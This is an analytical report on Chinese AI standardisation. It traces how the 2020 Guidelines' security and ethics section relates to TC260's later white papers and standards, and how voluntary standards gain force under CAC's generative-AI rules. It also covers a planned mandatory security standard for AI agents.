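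If the totals for 2025 and 2026 cover the same kinds of standard, China added around 60 in just over a year, and that increase alone would exceed the target of 50. It is plausible but not certain that China met this target, because "key" is not a legal category of standard. China seems more likely to have met the international target. Southern Metropolis Daily reported in November 2026 that China had led 78 international standards, far more than the target of 20, and leading a standard is more demanding than taking part in one. In December 2023, China had led only six in the joint AI subcommittee of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. The newer figure may well include standards from other bodies.

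The new documents include GB/Z 185-2026, a series on connecting AI agents so that they can work together. Reports differ on whether it has seven or eight documents. The 2020 Guidelines had no heading for agents, but the 2024 guidelines call for standards on agents' data interfaces and on coordination among several agents. The series is guidance, which committees can produce faster than a full standard. In July 2025, for example, SESEC reported that three guidance documents on AI models for industry were due to be finished within nine months. Guidance suits a technology that is still changing, but counting it as equal to an established standard exaggerates how much is settled.

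None of these totals measures how many companies follow the standards. The target of 1,000 companies does not measure this either. SESEC understands it as the number taking part in official promotion sessions, and a company can attend a session without changing its products. Better evidence would be the standards that companies declare for their products, the results of independent tests, or the standards that buyers require in contracts. CESI recognised the problem in 2021, when it recommended a system for assessing compliance and pilot zones for trying out standards. Four years later, the working group on trustworthy AI still listed promoting the new standard for evaluating algorithms among its next steps.

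## How did the security and ethics part connect to TC260's later standards?

The plan's influence can be tested more closely in Part H, on security and ethics, than in the other parts, because one committee, TC260, drafts most of the national standards in that area and published its own AI security plans in 2019, 2023 and 2025.

### What part H asks for

The Standardization Administration of China and its partners divided part H into six groups of security standards and one entry on ethics:

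| Group | Standards requested |
|---|---|
| Basics | Terminology; a reference framework; basic principles and requirements |
| Data, algorithms and models | Use of anonymous user data; security of AI data and of data labelling; reliability of algorithms and models |
| Technology and systems | Security of open-source frameworks, computing facilities and system engineering; guidelines for secure applications |
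| Management and services | Risk management; supply chains; secure operations; the capabilities a service provider needs |
| Testing and evaluation | Tests and indicators for algorithms, models, systems, service platforms, data and application risks |
| Products and applications | Smart door locks, smart speakers, smart risk control, smart customer service |
| Ethics | Effects of AI services on morals and the legal order, mainly in healthcare, transport and emergency rescue |

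Data labelling means attaching the right answer to each training example, often by hand. Labellers can leak or corrupt the data. "Smart risk control" presumably means software such as a bank's fraud detection.

The ethics entry is the vaguest. It gives no example of an ethical requirement, and neither does the list of priorities at the end of part H, which repeats healthcare and emergency response but omits transport.

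Most of the security entries deal with attacks on AI systems, data leaks, or unreliable systems. Part H doesn't mention discrimination, the loss of human control over AI, or systems that produce harmful text or pictures while working as designed. A committee could have put any of these under "application risks", which the testing group lists but doesn't explain. The entries closest to generated content are those on speech and image synthesis in part E.

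### TC260's white paper came first

The same six groups appear in the same order in TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, dated October 2019, nine months before the Guidelines.

Part H's priorities also include all seven standards that TC260 had chosen to write first: a security reference framework, dataset security, data labelling security, the trustworthiness of machine learning models, open-source framework security, an application security guide, and requirements for service capability. The English translation of part H uses "reliability" instead of "trustworthiness". Part H's four example products also appear in TC260's list, in the same order, but TC260 had a fifth, autonomous driving. The Guidelines may have left that to the separate plan for connected vehicles.

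So the 2020 Guidelines adopted TC260's scheme. It probably came through CESI, which is listed first among the white paper's institutional authors and also led the work on the 2020 system. The five regulators gave an existing list official backing and put ethics next to it, as CESI's 2018 framework had done. TC260 had no ethics group in 2019, but it recommended work on ethical principles, with a focus on algorithmic discrimination and bias, which part H leaves out.

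TC260 was aware of other risks that part H omits. Its white paper describes criminals in Zhejiang, Hubei and elsewhere who used synthetic speech in 2017 to pose as their victims' relatives. It proposes standards for detecting face-swapping and biased data, and discusses autonomous weapons, unemployment and liability for medical errors.

Little of this reached the six groups even in 2019, probably because TC260 defined AI security as a part of cybersecurity. Its definition covered preventing attacks, interference, illegal use and accidents, so that a system stays stable and reliable. "Controllability" was one of the attributes of a secure system, but it meant stopping people from abusing AI, deliberately or accidentally, rather than stopping an AI system from escaping its operators.

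### What TC260 wrote after 2020

In October 2019, TC260 had only two projects on AI security in general, and both were research studies. Its finished standards covered particular uses, such as fingerprint and iris recognition.

The first new document came on 5 January 2021, five months after the Guidelines. According to SESEC, it was a guide to preventing ethical risks in AI, including harm to social values, infringement of individual rights, unfairness and unclear responsibility. The guide belongs under part H's ethics entry, but it offers general measures for those who research, design, make, deploy or use AI, rather than singling out healthcare, transport and rescue as that entry does.

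The guide is one of TC260's practice guides, not a national standard. TC260's draft *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) explains that the committee's secretariat issues these guides to publicise standards and give practical advice. The January 2026 draft is a general guide to using AI securely. It provides the application guidelines requested in part H, a subject TC260 had been studying since 2019.

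The first national standard, GB/T 42888-2023, took longer. It sets security requirements for each stage of a machine learning algorithm's life and for services that use the algorithm, with methods for assessing them. Its project number dates from 2021, but the text was still awaiting approval in May 2023, when TC260's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023) called it China's first national standard on AI security. It took effect on 1 March 2024, according to *GB/T 42888-2023 Information security technology*, a page by the translation vendor Code of China.

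The 2023 white paper lists only one other TC260 standard on AI security in general, a framework for computing platforms that the committee had started in 2022 and was collecting comments on in draft. TC260 had published more standards for particular uses, including one on protecting biometric information in 2021 and four on face, voice, gene and gait data in 2022. None of the listed standards is specifically for door locks, speakers, risk control or customer service, the four products that part H picked out.

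By then, generative AI was changing the committee's agenda. CAC had issued rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021 and on "deep synthesis" (AI-made and AI-altered media) in November 2022. It published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. A month later, TC260 proposed four standards to add detail to these rules. They would cover training data for generative AI, manual data labelling, deep synthesis services, and automated decisions based on personal information.

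The white paper added a risk that part H does not mention, "online ideological security". TC260 argued that developers put their own political and moral views into a model, so a model built outside China may conflict with China's social consensus.

Much of TC260's later work dealt with what AI systems produce. On 25 August 2023, it adopted a practice guide on marking AI-generated content. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* connects the guide to CAC's final rules on generative AI. A mandatory marking standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect in September 2025 alongside CAC's marking rules. TC260 also published basic security requirements for generative AI services as a technical document in February 2024. These became a voluntary national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025.

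The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework goes furthest beyond part H. TC260 published it in September 2024 with CNCERT, China's computer emergency response centre, and updated it a year later. The risks it covers include the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 version added preventing loss of control as a principle. Here 安全 is closer to "safety" than to "security". But the Framework is non-binding, so it brought these risks into TC260's work without requiring anyone to address them.

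Matching the main documents to part H gives a mixed result:

| TC260's work | Date | Place in part H |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to ethical risks | 2021 | Ethics, though not limited to the named industries |
| Standard for assessing machine learning algorithms | 2023 | Data, algorithms and models; testing |
| Marking generated content | Guide 2023; mandatory standard 2025 | None |
| Requirements for generative AI services | 2024; national standard 2025 | Data and testing, but none for harmful content |
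| Standards on training data and data labelling for generative AI | 2025 | Data, algorithms and models |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024; updated 2025 | None |
| Emergency response guide for generative AI | Draft 2024; final 2025 | Management and services (secure operations) |
| Application security guide | Draft 2026 | Technology and systems |

The emergency guide puts new content under an old heading. In 2019, TC260 had already included emergency response in its description of secure operations. The guide applies this to generative AI, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues note that the guide covers both AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

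### Did the plan or CAC's rules drive this work?

The early documents are the best evidence of the plan's influence. TC260 issued the ethics guide before any of the three CAC rules. The machine learning project has a 2021 number, so it probably also predates the first rule, which came in December 2021. The 2023 white paper cites the Guidelines as part of China's early preparation for AI security standards.

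The scheme also carried over into the draft AI security standards system that TC260 published in January 2025, in effect its own replacement for the security half of part H. MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists five categories: foundations, management, key technologies, testing, and products and applications. TC260 seems to have merged the two technical groups from 2019 and kept the other four.

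But a standard's match with part H is weak evidence that the Guidelines influenced it, because part H's groups are so broad that most security standards would fit into one of them. TC260 had also proposed the scheme and the seven priority standards itself, so it might well have written the same documents without the Guidelines.

The record of the seven priorities suggests that the plan had limited power to get standards written. When CAC published its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, only the machine learning standard of the seven was near completion. Dataset security and data labelling had been priorities since 2019, but the 2025 standards on these subjects were specifically for generative AI. TC260 had justified them as support for CAC's rules. The application guide was still a draft in 2026. TC260's May 2023 list has no separate standard for a security reference framework, open-source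 frameworks or service capability.

CAC's rules better explain the timing and why TC260 took up generated content. TC260's standards were already supporting government rules before generative AI became prominent. TC260 says its 2022 standard on vehicle data effectively supported the government's trial rules on the same subject. The 2025 draft system also had a purpose other than carrying out the 2020 plan. According to SESEC, TC260 developed it in response to China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to help implement the Governance Framework, which CAC had endorsed. The consultation closed on 21 February 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closes consultation on draft “Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)”* lists no later step.

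CAC's rules seem to have had more effect than the 2020 Guidelines on which standards TC260 finished after 2022. The two influences are not completely separate, since CAC also signed the Guidelines. The spread of ChatGPT and similar systems also put pressure on regulators and standards-writers at the same time, and TC260 discussed these systems at length in 2023. The Guidelines' clearest contribution was to make TC260's way of sorting the work official.

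### How a voluntary standard gains force

The requirements for generative AI services show why a regulator's needs matter. CAC's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires the provider to register its model and pass a security assessment before release.

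Under Article 4, the provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, treats others fairly in business, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. These are broad goals, and a company could not tell from them alone how many bad answers would be too many.

GB/T 45654-2025 fills this gap. According to Zhang and colleagues, it turns the goals of the Interim Measures into concrete criteria for assessing a model before release. It covers 31 kinds of risk, in areas that closely follow Article 4: content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. It sets numerical thresholds, and its requirements run from training data collection to monitoring after release.

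A company that wants to release a chatbot to the public in China can legally ignore GB/T 45654-2025, because the standard is voluntary. But if the chatbot falls under Article 17, the company cannot lawfully release it without passing the assessment, and the standard is the most detailed official description of a good result. A company that designed its own tests would probably have to persuade the regulator that they were just as strict, so following the standard is safer.

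The February 2024 version was not yet a national standard, but companies had much the same reason to follow it, because CAC's rules required them to pass an assessment. A document's formal status is therefore a poor guide to its practical effect. GB/T 42888-2023, on machine learning algorithms, is voluntary, like GB/T 45654-2025, but it would have comparable force only if a regulator relied on it in a similar way.

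The European Union has a more explicit version of this arrangement. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but under the AI Act, providers of the models with the greatest systemic risk may use it to show that they comply with the law. Providers that do not sign it must show equivalent compliance in another way. China's Interim Measures came out almost two years before GB/T 45654-2025 and could not have named it, so the connection there depends more on how officials carry out the assessments.

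This force applies only where the regulation does. A company that uses a model internally, without offering it to the public, does not have to pass an Article 17 assessment. Zhang and colleagues find that China's current measures mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophic risks. The Governance Framework discusses loss of control, but companies do not have to pass a comparable test for that risk before release.

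### A mandatory standard for AI agents

The government has chosen a more direct route for AI agents, through a mandatory standard. SAC's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) adds this standard, on basic security requirements for agent applications, to the national plan. The notice is dated 27 June 2026, and SAC issued it on 29 June. SESEC's *SAC Approves Key Mandatory Standards involving Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports the project together with vehicle standards that SAC approved on 1 July, which may be why some accounts date the project to July.

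The agent standard is first in a batch of 29 projects, most of them for machinery such as saws, compressors and farm equipment. It is the only one for which SAC ordered an English version at the same time. The drafters are China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT.

CAC is in charge of the standard and entrusts the technical work to TC260, as is usual for mandatory standards. The two bodies had a different relationship with the generative AI requirements, which TC260 wrote as a voluntary text and which gained force from CAC's rules. CAC is responsible for this standard itself, and companies will have to comply with it directly once it takes effect.

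The project fits part H's group for products and applications, although only the 2024 Guidelines have a heading for agents. A more immediate influence was probably a policy document on agents that CAC, NDRC and MIIT issued on 8 May 2026, seven weeks before SAC's notice. Ma reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that the three bodies called for key national standards on agents, including protocols for connecting them.

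TC260 is also preparing voluntary guidance. On 29 July 2026, it opened a two-week consultation on a practice guide to the security of interactions involving agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*. The mandatory standard will take longer. SAC allowed 18 months for it, the longest in the batch, so it is due around the end of 2027.
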